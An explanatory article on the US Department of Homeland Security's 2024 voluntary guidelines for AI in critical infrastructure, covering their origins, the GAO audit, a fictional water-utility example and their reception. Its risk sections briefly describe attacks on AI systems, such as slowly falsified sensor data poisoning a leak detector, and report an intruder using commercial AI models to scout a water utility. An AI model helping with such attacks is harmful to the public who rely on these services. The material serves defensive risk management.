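# The US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 AI Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure

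## What are the guidelines, and why did DHS write them?

*Mitigating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk* is a set of guidelines that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released on 29 April 2024. It advises the companies and public bodies that run essential services, such as electricity, drinking water and banking, on using AI safely and guarding against attacks that involve it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, led the drafting. President Joe Biden had ordered the work six months earlier in Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging directive to federal agencies on AI.

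The guidelines are 28 pages long, according to SC Media's *Defending infrastructure, securing systems key to CISA's new AI guidelines*. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* describes them as applying broadly to all 16 sectors that federal policy counts as critical infrastructure. Following them is voluntary. In its announcement, DHS (2024) presented a strategy that the owners and users of infrastructure "can consider". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, likewise refers in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to guidelines that owners and operators ("operators" for short) "can follow".

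On the day of the release, the White House described the guidelines as the first on AI safety and security for critical infrastructure operators (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions*, 2024). Industrial Cyber notes that some sectors had already developed their own guidance, so the description is accurate, at most, for guidance covering every sector. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, made the narrower and more defensible claim that this was her agency's first analysis of AI risks across sectors.

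### Critical infrastructure and the agencies responsible for it

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Congress adopted that wording shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Because the definition depends on the consequences of loss, systems as different as a pumping station and a payment network can both qualify. The 16 critical infrastructure sectors include energy, water and wastewater, and financial services, along with less obvious ones such as commercial facilities and food and agriculture.

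Most of this infrastructure is in non-federal hands, so DHS was writing largely for organisations that it does not run. The White House acknowledged this non-federal ownership in its *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), which Biden issued the day after DHS released the guidelines and which leaves the owners primarily responsible for securing their own assets. As the Congressional Research Service points out, federal efforts to reduce risk therefore often depend on whether private companies are willing to take part and to pay for improvements.

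Under the memorandum, the Secretary of Homeland Security sets strategy and coordinates the federal effort. CISA, which Congress established in 2018, acts as National Coordinator. Its job includes looking for risks that spread from one sector to another, such as a power failure that stops water pumps.

Each sector also has a lead agency, formally called a "sector risk management agency" (here, a "sector agency"), which works with the industry day to day and is supposed to know its equipment and practices. CISA's *Sector Risk Management Agencies* lists the Department of Energy for energy, the Environmental Protection Agency for water and the Treasury for financial services. DHS leads eight sectors by itself, including dams, chemicals and communications, and shares the lead on two more. So DHS both collected other agencies' findings on AI and had to produce its own.

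The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is relevant here because it had already written a general method for managing the risks of AI. It is part of the Department of Commerce and does not lead any sector.

### The duties in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.3 contains its provisions on infrastructure (Federal Register, 2023). Each task in the section uses the results of the one before.

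The sector agencies, and other agencies with regulatory power over infrastructure, had 90 days to send DHS an assessment of the risks of AI in their sectors, and had to send another at least once a year. Biden required them to assess certain risks, including how the use of AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyber attacks, and to consider how to reduce those vulnerabilities. They had to coordinate with CISA so that someone would look at the risks across sectors. The president has less control over independent regulators, and Biden only encouraged them to contribute.

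The White House reported on 29 January 2024, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), that all nine sector agencies had delivered their assessments on time. GAO later found gaps in all 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections, which are a subsector of government facilities.

The guidelines were due next, within 180 days of the order. DHS had to "incorporate as appropriate the AI Risk Management Framework", as well as "other appropriate security guidance", into "relevant safety and security guidelines" for operators. It had to coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, the sector agencies and any other regulators the Secretary of Homeland Security chose.

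The words "as appropriate" let DHS judge how much of NIST's framework suited infrastructure, and Biden did not require it to keep any particular part. On a plain reading, DHS could have worked the framework into existing advice for each sector instead of writing a new document. DHS chose to issue one text for all 16 sectors, with a four-part strategy that matches the framework's four functions.

Biden's executive order required the president's national security adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, to coordinate steps to make the guidelines mandatory, in whole or in part, "through regulatory or other appropriate action". They were to do this within 240 days of the guidelines' completion. Counting from 29 April 2024, that period ended in late December, a few weeks before President Donald Trump revoked the order.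 The guidelines were therefore voluntary when DHS published them, but Biden had planned them as a step towards regulation. His memorandum of 30 April was consistent with this plan, since it made minimum security requirements for infrastructure a primary responsibility of the federal government.

### NIST's framework

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023, nine months before the order. Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST prepared it through workshops and two public drafts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes it as a resource to help organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems manage the risks and make the systems trustworthy. Use of the framework is voluntary. NIST meant it to suit any sector and any application, which is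 its main attraction but also its main limitation for infrastructure.

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. This puts a remote chance of a regional blackout on the same scale as a daily chance of a misfiled invoice. Either may be hard to quantify, and NIST acknowledges that there was no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use.

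The practical core of the framework is four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) explains in detail. Under Govern, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks and what policies they work under. Under Map, it establishes what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks, both before and after the system goes into service. Under Manage, it decides which risks to deal with first and acts on them.

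NIST says the functions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order. Govern applies throughout the other three. Most users would then start with Map, because by the end of it an organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead with the system. After that, organisations repeat the work because the system and its surroundings change.

### Why infrastructure needed its own version

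The AI RMF is the same text for a clothing retailer and a water company. NIST's definition of safety, which it took from an international technical standard, shows how much that leaves out. A safe AI system is one that does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

Someone has to define the conditions under which a system must remain safe. For software that recommends shirts, there is little to define, because a poor recommendation endangers nobody. But a water company that wants software to adjust the amount of chlorine in its supply has to decide whether the system must remain safe when a sensor fails, a storm changes the quality of the river water overnight, or an intruder feeds it false readings. Settling these questions takes knowledge of water treatment that a general framework cannot supply, and people who know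 power grids may well answer them differently.

NIST advised organisations to handle safety risks according to their context and severity, to give the most urgent attention to risks of serious injury or death, and to align with any guidelines their sector already has. It declined to say how much risk is acceptable, so each organisation sets its own limit where no law or sector rule does. That is reasonable when the organisation bears most of the harm from its mistakes, but less so when a utility's mistake could leave a town without power.

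Even standard precautions may need rethinking for critical infrastructure. NIST's approaches to safety include the ability to shut a system down if it stops working as intended. That is a sensible last resort in an office, but software that helps balance supply and demand on an electricity grid can be switched off safely only if people or simpler equipment can take over immediately.

NIST has since taken up the problem itself. In April 2026 it announced plans for a profile that would adapt the AI RMF to critical infrastructure. The concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, lists what operators need that many other users of AI can do without. Operators need systems that behave predictably, lose performance gradually under strain, and fail safely. They also have to fit AI into old equipment and into assets spread over long distances. The note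 came two years too late to influence DHS, but it supports the view that operators needed more than the general framework. NIST is also revising the 2023 version of that framework, according to its current page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

The AI RMF also met only part of DHS's security needs. NIST wrote it mainly for organisations involved in building or using AI, but a power company that uses no AI can still be attacked by someone who does. DHS therefore had to cover attacks carried out with AI as well as the failings of operators' own systems. This may be one reason why Biden told the department to draw on other security guidance too.

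### Drafting and release

According to Industrial Cyber, DHS worked on the guidelines with the Department of Commerce, the sector agencies and the relevant independent regulators, a list that closely matches the one in the order. DHS started from CISA's analysis of the January sector assessments and published the guidelines exactly three months after the deadline for those assessments.

Every drafter on that list is a government body. Operators may have had some influence earlier, because some sector agencies consulted outside parties for their assessments; GAO mentions "stakeholder coordination" among their methods. It is hard to tell how much of the operators' input reached the final text.

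Axios' *AI executive order hits 6-month mark* (2024) gives the deadline as Saturday, 27 April 2024, the 180th day after the order. DHS published the guidelines on Monday, 29 April. The White House announced the same day that agencies had completed all of the order's 180-day tasks on schedule.

DHS presented two other products of the order at about the same time. One was the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which section 4.3 also required. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reproduces the department's announcement of 26 April. The founding notice, DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), allows up to 35 members, with the Secretary as non-voting chair, and limits the Board to giving advice. The Board began with 22 members, including the chief executives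 of Alphabet and OpenAI, infrastructure operators, public officials, academics and civil rights leaders. The guidelines came out three days after the announcement, and the Board does not appear among their drafters.

The other was a report to the president on the misuse of AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office prepared it under section 4.4 of the order. DHS announced the report together with the guidelines but, as MeriTalk reported, published only selected portions.

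## What uses and risks did they identify, and how good was the evidence?

CISA helped shape the sector assessments before analysing them for the guidelines. According to GAO, it held a workshop with the sector agencies in November 2023 on risks that cross sectors, and in December it gave them a template and a paper on types of AI risk and ways to reduce them. Most agencies followed this material, which probably explains some of the similarities that CISA later found between sectors.

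Industry also contributed. Every sector has at least one coordinating council, a private-sector body whose members include operators and trade associations. Seventeen of 18 councils told GAO that their sector agency had asked for their views on the risks of AI.

### What operators used AI for

The agencies listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which CISA sorted into ten categories, but GAO's counts for the categories add up to exactly 150.

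| Category | What the AI is for | Number of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Operational awareness | Getting a clearer picture of an organisation's operations | 22 |
| Performance optimisation | Making a process more efficient, such as a supply chain | 22 |
| Automation of operations | Doing routine tasks, such as data entry | 21 |
| Event detection | Spotting changes, such as an unusual heart rate | 19 |
| Forecasting | Predicting trends or events, such as future sales | 16 |
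| Research and development | Developing new products, services or technologies | 14 |
| Systems planning | Designing new systems, such as computer networks | 14 |
| Customer service automation | Answering common questions or processing orders | 10 |
| Modelling and simulation | Imitating real situations, such as road traffic | 7 |
| Physical security | Protecting a site, for instance with surveillance | 5 |

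Industrial Cyber, which quotes the guidelines at length, reports that the most common uses involved predictive AI. This software finds patterns in data to estimate or classify something, whereas generative AI produces text, images or computer code. Operators had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated. For example, a water company with alarms on its pumps might add software that detects a failing pump sooner. The agencies expected operators to use AI for more complex work later.

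The number of uses in a category is a poor guide to how much operators relied on them. Optimisation is joint first in the table and forecasting is fifth, but the agencies reported relatively low adoption of both, as well as of modelling and simulation. All of these involve more complex logic or less certain results than, say, automating data entry. The list may also mix actual uses with potential ones, since GAO accepted both when it checked the assessments.

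Outsiders could not easily tell what the totals covered. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in June 2024. While preparing for it, the centre's researchers found that the guidelines did not specify the 150 uses, so they looked for examples in finance, energy and water themselves. The Treasury and the Department of Energy had published fairly comprehensive reports, but the Department of Energy's summary discussed AI that could help control energy infrastructure without specifying whether it was generative AI or an older kind. The Environmental Protection Agency's material on water was dated and short on detail, so the researchers turned to academic journals. Many of the uses they read about existed only in theory or in limited trials, including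 an irrigation system that its designers had never tested in the field.

Crichton and colleagues could not establish how many of the thousands of organisations in these three sectors used AI, or for what. They found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. This fits the agencies' account of cautious adoption, but both the finding and the account rest on incomplete reporting.

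These findings describe early 2024. Most of the assessments already pointed to rising adoption, and DHS warned in the guidelines that generative AI might change the results of later rounds. The counts are therefore a poor basis for judging what operators run today.

### Three categories of risk

A CISA paper from December 2023 divided AI risks into attacks that someone carries out with AI, attacks on AI systems themselves, and failures in the way people design and implement AI. DHS kept these categories in the guidelines. The sector agencies therefore started with them, rather than CISA deriving them from the agencies' assessments.

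Attacks using AI are physical or cyber attacks on infrastructure that someone uses AI to plan, automate, strengthen or scale up. *Security Snippets*, a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Hogan Lovells, mentions autonomous malware, attacks with autonomous vehicles or other machines, and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access.

*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes a real intrusion in January 2026, two years after the assessments, at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. An unknown intruder broke into the utility's office network and used commercial AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI for much of the technical work. Anthropic's model, Claude, identified a system that linked the office network to the industrial equipment and flagged it as a valuable target, although the intruder had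 shown no earlier interest in such equipment. The attempt to get into that system failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the utility's controls.

Dragos concluded that AI had reduced the time and expertise the intruder needed but had not supplied new techniques. In early 2024, the sector agencies had similarly expected adversaries to use AI to extend and improve their existing cyber tactics. One failed attempt is weak support for a forecast covering 16 sectors, but it shows that the risk was more than hypothetical.

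Attacks targeting AI systems are aimed at the operator's own AI. Hogan Lovells lists tampering with algorithms or data, disguising an input so that the system misreads it, interrupting the service, and extracting the model or information about the data behind it. If a gas company uses AI to detect pipeline leaks, for example, an intruder who can alter the pressure readings could hide a real leak or cause so many false alarms that the company shuts down a sound pipeline.

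Failures in design and implementation are shortcomings in how people plan, build or run an AI system that make it malfunction or behave in unintended ways, even without an attacker. Hogan Lovells includes among these failures poor maintenance, statistical bias, relying on AI too much or too little, and brittleness, which is the tendency of a system to work well in familiar conditions and badly in others. For example, software that learned to forecast electricity demand using data from ten mild winters might greatly underestimate demand in a severe cold spell, leaving the grid short of power when people need heating.

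One incident can belong to more than one category. Suppose the gas company lets its leak detector relearn what is normal from each week's readings, without checking where the readings come from. An intruder falsifies them slightly more each week until the software classifies a leak as normal. This is an attack on an AI system, but it is also a design failure, because a check on the data could have stopped it. If the company recognises only one of these, it may remove the intruder but leave the flaw in place, or repair the software without realising that someone is inside the network. An agency estimating how often each kind of incident happens would also have to avoid counting this one twice.

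### The audit of the assessments

In December 2024 GAO published an audit of all 17 sector assessments. Its staff had reviewed federal guidance, including NIST's AI RMF, and selected six activities they considered the foundation of a sound AI risk assessment. They confirmed the choice with experts, some of them at DHS. GAO rated an activity as "fully" addressed if the assessment covered every element of it and "partly" addressed if it covered at least one.

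| Activity | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifying potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identifying mitigations | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Mapping mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

To identify a risk fully, an agency had to record the threat, the weakness it could exploit, the likelihood of this happening, and the harm it would do. Most agencies covered threats, weaknesses and harm. Only one assessment gave likelihoods, and it must have lacked something else, because GAO marked it as partial too. No agency measured both likelihood and harm, so none evaluated the level of risk.

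Mapping mitigations to risks means stating which risk each precaution is meant to reduce. The agencies proposed many precautions, including testing, backup systems, "kill switches" for compromised AI, and tracking where data comes from, but they were much less clear about what each was for. One assessment described risks from using AI to run communications networks and mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping the networks reliable, but GAO found that it did not name them. Another listed ways to reduce the risk of attacks using AI without linking them to the specific risks it had identified.

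No assessment fully addressed more than three of the six activities. GAO did not say which sectors had which gaps, because the information might be sensitive, but it did publish totals for each sector. These show that the weakest assessment, which identified neither risks nor mitigations, must be the one on government facilities. It fully addressed two activities and did not address the other four at all. CISA had written the instructions, but the nine assessments it was responsible for were no more complete than most, each fully addressing three activities.

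### Why likelihood matters

Suppose a utility is worried about two ways in which its AI systems could fail. One failure would cost $10 million and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The other would cost $1 million and has a 30% chance. Multiplying the cost by the probability gives the expected cost, which is the average loss per year over a long period:

- $10 million × 0.01 = $100,000 a year
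- $1 million × 0.30 = $300,000 a year

Ranking the failures by impact alone puts the $10 million failure first, but ranking them by expected cost puts the $1 million failure first. A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year and completely prevents one of the failures would therefore be worth buying to prevent the $1 million failure but not, on average, the $10 million one. The utility cannot make that comparison without knowing which failure the safeguard prevents, so an assessment that does not map mitigations to risks is of little help even if its estimates are good.

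The estimates can be rough and still show which failure to rank first. If the chance of the $10 million failure is 1%, the $1 million failure has the higher expected cost whenever its chance is above 10%. An engineer could therefore rank the $1 million failure first knowing only that it would happen somewhere between one year in five and one year in two.

Expected cost alone is an incomplete measure of risk. A utility might survive a $1 million loss every few years but be ruined by a single $10 million loss, and deaths or a regional blackout are hard to express in dollars. Attackers also adapt to defences, so the frequency of past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones. These are good reasons to give catastrophes extra weight, but someone still has to judge how likely a catastrophe is.

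Federal agencies have often ranked infrastructure by the consequences of losing it. The Congressional Research Service describes a DHS programme that judged the importance of individual sites by the deaths, economic loss, evacuations and damage to national security that losing them could cause. CISA and others involved later said that the results were of little use. The programme's criteria also changed, and some states lacked the expertise to model their own infrastructure, so its problems do not prove that considering likelihood as well would have made the results useful.

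### What the audit means for the guidelines

GAO examined the assessments and DHS's instructions for writing them. It did not audit the guidelines, so its findings provide no direct evidence that the advice to operators is wrong. It listed the guidelines' publication among the improvements that DHS and CISA had made since January 2024.

The assessments gave CISA reasonable material for describing how sectors used AI, what might go wrong and which precautions were available, but almost nothing for deciding which risks were greatest, either within a sector or across all 16. Any ranking in the guidelines would have had to come from elsewhere, such as the existing government policy that DHS also drew on.

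Much of the advice could be sound without a ranking. Testing an AI system before connecting it to a pump makes sense whether the chance of failure is 1% or 30%. The lack of a ranking matters more to a small water company that can afford only two of twenty precautions. DHS sensibly told operators to consider their own sector and circumstances when assessing risks, but this leaves such a company to make estimates that nearly all the federal agencies had failed to supply.

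### Explanations and follow-up

The agencies told GAO that 90 days had been too short. Most also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they had little data on the uses or the risks. MeriTalk reported that David Hinchman, one of the GAO directors in charge of the audit, said agencies were "really just beginning this journey" and had only started to keep the necessary records.

Both explanations are plausible, but incomplete instructions fit the pattern of gaps better. CISA's template had sections for the method, the uses and risks, and the mitigations, and nearly every agency supplied these at least in part. According to GAO, the instructions did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or how mitigations map to risks, and the assessments fell short on these same points. Haste alone would probably have left different gaps in different sectors. Even so, the agencies could have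 done more. The NIST guidance on risk assessment that GAO consulted dates from 2012, long before the order, and one assessment did include likelihoods.

In August 2024, CISA issued a new template that covered how mitigations map to particular uses and introduced percentages or rankings for risks. GAO found that it still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk. GAO recommended that DHS quickly close the remaining gaps and share the updates with every sector agency. CISA had planned a workshop and new guidance for the sectors it leads, but had not said whether the other agencies would receive the improvements.

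DHS accepted the recommendation in a letter of 2 December 2024. It promised guidance with scores for consequences and likelihood, and set a target date of 31 March 2025. That was two months after the next assessments were due, although DHS said it was already discussing the new approach with the agencies.

DHS missed the target, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open. As of February 2026, DHS expected to finish by 31 March 2027, two years later than first planned. It attributed the delay to a review of infrastructure policy under Executive Order 14239, which Trump issued in March 2025 to give states and local governments more responsibility for preparedness. DHS said the government had paused work on Biden's April 2024 infrastructure memorandum during the review. It did not expect final instructions for agencies before June 2026, and said it would then need more time to plan and carry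 out the work.

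## What do they ask an operator to do?

DHS grouped its advice under the four functions of NIST's framework. One of them, Govern, covers who is responsible for AI. According to Industrial Cyber, DHS wants an operator's leaders to "take ownership of safety and security outcomes", embrace "radical transparency" and make security a top business priority. If an AI system closes the wrong valve, an executive should be accountable, as well as the technician who installed it.

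Paganini (2024), in *CISA guidelines to protect critical infrastructure against AI-based threats*, quotes DHS as calling this approach "secure by design". The phrase comes from software development, where it means considering security from the start instead of adding it later. For an operator that buys its AI, the start is when it writes its requirements for vendors. Paganini adds that DHS placed Govern within enterprise risk management, the process an organisation already uses to manage its financial, legal and physical risks. A power company's directors would therefore consider AI risks alongside storm damage and divide one budget between them.

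Under Map, the operator first lists every current or proposed use of AI, as Reed explains in *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*. Including proposed uses gives the operator a chance to reject a system before paying for it. The operator then records the risks of each use in its own setting, covering attacks using AI, attacks on AI, and failures in design and implementation.

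The inventory can be hard to compile because some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so an operator may own AI that it never decided to buy. This warning comes from later guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which CISA and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published in December 2025 with agencies from five other countries.

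Under Measure, DHS asks for repeatable methods and metrics, so that operators can compare results from month to month. Operators can develop their own process for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), suited to where the system will work. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does the job the operator needs. A leak detector that catches 95% of leaks in the vendor's test pipe, as specified, might still be useless on noisy iron mains from the 1930s.

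Reed reports that operators should test continuously for errors, security weaknesses and failures to comply with rules. Passing one test is not enough because a model can become less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC call this drift and note that a change to the industrial process can also affect a model's performance.

According to Reed, Manage means regularly providing money and staff, and applying controls to the risks the operator has mapped and measured. A control may reduce one risk or several. The sector agencies had suggested some controls specific to AI, such as checking data sets and models, having people oversee automated processes, and setting rules for how staff use AI. They also suggested familiar ones, such as training and incident response plans.

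### What DHS added and what it left open

Most of this structure is NIST's. DHS's main addition was the three risk categories, which give an operator a starting list for Map.

DHS also narrowed the subject to safety and security. NIST's framework covers other harms, including unfairness. CISA and ASD's ACSC point this out when they exclude such issues from their own advice. DHS listed statistical bias as a possible cause of failure, but a bank that uses AI to assess loans, or a hospital that uses it to decide which patients to see first, would still have good reason to consult NIST's framework on fair treatment.

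Operators still choose which risks to address and which controls to use, because AI risks are "highly contextual", in DHS's words as quoted by SecurityWeek. DHS expected some sectors to keep refining their own advice. It also recognised that some operators design AI systems while others buy them. Even an operator that had no part in designing a system may have some responsibility for how it runs, maintains and retires the system.

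### When a vendor supplies the AI

Some of the guidelines apply to vendors as well as operators. DHS told operators to find out where they depend on AI vendors and to "share and delineate mitigation responsibilities accordingly", which means agreeing with vendors on who will do what about each risk (quoted in Duo's *DHS Releases AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*).

Neither the vendor nor the operator knows enough to manage the risks alone. The vendor that built the model may not know that a particular tank must always hold water for firefighters, and the operator, who does know this, often cannot examine the model or the data behind it. Each may assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

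An operator that cannot inspect a model can still compare its outputs with what happened, but only for conditions that appear in the operator's records. If the hottest day on record reached 38°C, the comparison is little guide to how the model will perform at 42°C. Someone with access to the training data could check whether it included hotter places, but the operator has to rely on what the vendor says. The vendor may also update the model, and the operator's test results would then apply to a version that is no longer running.

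Full access might not solve the problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC say it is often hard to trace why large language models and deep learning systems produce a particular result. They consider it an open question whether the available tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

The guidelines' advice relies heavily on contracts. An operator should require the vendor to provide details of a product's AI features, a list of its software components, and the location where the model is hosted. The vendor should report any sign that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. The contract should also restrict what the vendor does with the operator's data and set out when the operator can turn AI features off. These terms are sensible, but a small town buying a standard product may not have the bargaining power to get them.

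DHS returned to the division of responsibilities in November 2024 with a separate framework. It assigns voluntary responsibilities to five groups, including AI developers and infrastructure operators, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Developers should test models for possible biases, weaknesses and ways they could fail, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). They should also support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. Independent assessment is probably the best remedy for a small operator, because one qualified assessor could examine a model for many customers, but it requires the developer to agree to open the model to the assessor.

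### An illustration: a city water utility

The utility in this example and all its figures are fictional. The utility pumps treated water into raised tanks, and the water flows downhill from there to homes. The city uses an average of 1,000 cubic metres (m³) an hour. The tanks hold 10,000 m³, and the utility keeps 4,000 m³ of that in reserve for fires and burst pipes.

Electricity is cheaper at night, so the utility wants to buy a model that forecasts demand for the next 24 hours and schedules the pumps to run when power costs least. The idea is realistic, since *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of progress in the United States, cites studies that found that using AI to schedule pumps saved energy.

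Under Govern, the general manager takes responsibility for the system and agrees to report its failures as well as its savings to the city council. The utility authorizes Helen Brandt, its head of operations, to switch the model off without permission from the vendor or a committee. When she is off duty, the shift supervisor has the same authority, because tanks can run low overnight.

Under Map, her staff add the model to the inventory before the utility signs a contract:

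| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Demand forecasts and pump schedules |
| Status | Proposed |
| Purpose | Reduce electricity costs while keeping at least 4,000 m³ in the tanks |
| Vendor's role | Runs and updates the model on its own servers |
| Data used | Hourly water flow, tank levels, weather forecasts and the calendar |
| Control of equipment | None; staff approve each schedule and enter it themselves |
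| Worst likely result | Too little water for firefighters, and low pressure in homes |
| Who can switch it off | Helen Brandt, or the shift supervisor when she is off duty |

They then record one risk from each of DHS's categories:

- **Attack using AI:** a criminal uses AI to imitate the voice of the vendor's engineer and asks the shift supervisor for a password.
- **Attack on the AI system:** an intruder falsifies the flow readings, so the model forecasts low demand and schedules too little pumping.
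- **Failure in design:** the model learned from ordinary summers and underestimates how much water people use in a heatwave.

Under Measure, the utility tests the model on past data. It gives the vendor its older records but holds back the two most recent years, because it has no other way to be sure that the model was not trained on the test data. It tests the model on one of these years and keeps the other in reserve. For each day of the test year, the model has to forecast demand using only information available the day before.

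The utility can base its pass mark on a real contest. Alvisi, Franchini and colleagues (2025), in *Battle of Water Demand Forecasting*, describe how 31 teams forecast hourly demand in ten districts of an Italian water network over four separate weeks. The average error was below 10% of a district's average flow in most cases. The utility decides that the model must meet three conditions:

1. Its average hourly error is no more than 10% of average flow, or 100 m³.
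2. It is more accurate than a simple forecast that averages demand at the same hour of the week over the previous four weeks.
3. When staff replay its schedules against the real demand, the tanks never fall below 4,000 m³.

The first condition is probably lenient, because forecasts in the contest tended to be better where flow was higher, and the city uses more than three times as much water as the largest of the ten districts. On the other hand, the organisers gave the teams the actual weather in place of a forecast, while the utility has to use the imperfect weather forecasts it would have had at the time.

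The simple forecast can be hard to beat. Thirty of the 31 teams used AI methods, yet Alvisi and colleagues found that the four-week average would have come 12th, ahead of about two-thirds of the entries. A utility could produce that forecast in a spreadsheet. If the vendor's model is no better, the utility has little reason to accept the extra risk.

The third condition is necessary because an average can hide a dangerous pattern. One forecast might be 100 m³ too high in one hour and 100 m³ too low in the next, so the errors cancel out. Another might be 100 m³ too low every hour. Both have an average error of 10%, but over a day the second leaves the tanks short by:

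100 m³ × 24 = 2,400 m³

If the schedule was supposed to leave 5,000 m³ in the tanks at the end of the day, they would hold only 2,600 m³, well below the reserve. A large error in a single hour matters less. In nearly all the contest's districts, the forecasts' largest hourly error on the first day averaged more than 20% of mean flow. For this city, a 20% error lasting one hour would be only 200 m³.

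The model meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the tanks fall to 3,600 m³ during a July heatwave. The vendor changes the schedules so that planned storage never drops below 6,500 m³. This reduces the savings, but even a 10% shortfall all day would leave 4,100 m³. The utility repeats the test on the year that it kept in reserve, since the vendor now knows about the July heatwave.

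Testing on whole years is worth the effort, because a vendor that could choose its own test week might make a poor model look good. In the contest, even the winning team ranked near the bottom for at least one combination of district, week and measure of error.

Under Manage, the utility ranks the heatwave as its top risk, because the test showed that a heatwave could drain the reserve and hot summers are common. It then matches each risk with a control and agrees with the vendor on who will do what. GAO found that the matching of risks with controls was incomplete or absent in every sector assessment.

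| Risk | Utility's task | Vendor's task |
|---|---|---|
| Fake call from the vendor | Call back on the number in the contract | Never ask for passwords by phone |
| Falsified flow readings | Compare them with separate gauges on the tanks | Warn the utility about implausible readings |
| Heatwave | Schedule extra pumping when the forecast is above 35°C | Keep the planned minimum at 6,500 m³ |

Staff continue to measure the model's error every week. Brandt switches the model off if the week's average error exceeds 10%, if the gauges and the flow readings disagree, or if the tanks fall below 5,000 m³. That last limit is 1,000 m³ above the reserve, so even if every pump has stopped, staff have about an hour at average demand before the tanks reach the reserve, and less during the evening peak.

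As a fallback, staff start and stop the pumps by hand, following a printed timetable and checking the tank gauges. This uses more daytime electricity but keeps the water flowing, so switching the model off unnecessarily does little harm. Staff practise this manual operation once a month, because CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to work without it.

### What the guidelines do not supply

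The guidelines are voluntary, so the utility does not have to do any of this. Reed, Duo, Industrial Cyber and SC Media mention no numerical limits, such as a maximum error or a minimum testing period. They also mention no audit, certificate or reporting system for checking whether an operator has followed the advice. Another utility could accept an error of 25%, test its model for one week and still say that it follows the guidelines.

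The 2025 advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC is also voluntary, but it is more specific in places. It includes a fictional plan for using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The plan's safety and security requirements include a limit on network use. False alarms must be "rare" and give staff enough context to act on them, but the requirements give no figure for how many are acceptable. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

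DHS had a good reason not to set one limit for everyone, since a 10% forecasting error may be harmless in a city with large tanks but dangerous in one with small tanks. DHS could still have asked each operator to write down its own limit and show the test results to a regulator or another outsider, but none of the four accounts mentions such a request.

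## How were they received, and what became of them?

Most of the people quoted in the security press when DHS released the guidelines worked for companies that sell security products or advice. Tim Rawlins, a director at the security consultancy NCC Group, told SC Media that the guidelines were "an excellent step" towards advising organisations with very sensitive systems. Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer at AppOmni, which sells security software for cloud applications, also welcomed them but wanted something more concrete. He asked for reference architectures (template designs that engineers can adapt), configuration checklists and code samples.

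Jason Keirstead of Cyware approved of the guidelines' emphasis on governance. He told Enterprise Security Tech that CISA should also promote AI as a way to defend infrastructure, especially by combining scattered data to uncover hidden threats. Cyware sells software for sharing threat information, so Keirstead was close to asking CISA to promote his company's line of business.

None of the three runs infrastructure, and neither outlet quoted an operator, a trade union or a civil liberties group. An operator could have said what following the guidelines would cost, and a union might have asked whether the staff who are supposed to take over when a system fails would still be employed. The Georgetown researchers, who had no product to sell, had difficulty finding out what the 150 uses of AI were, which supports Thacker's complaint about the lack of detail.

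### Should the advice have been more specific, or binding?

Duo, which belongs to a security vendor, pointed out that the guidelines were not mandatory and that industry experts had called for regulation. This complaint differs from Thacker's because how detailed rules are doesn't depend on whether they are mandatory. A law could, for example, require every operator to test its AI without saying how.

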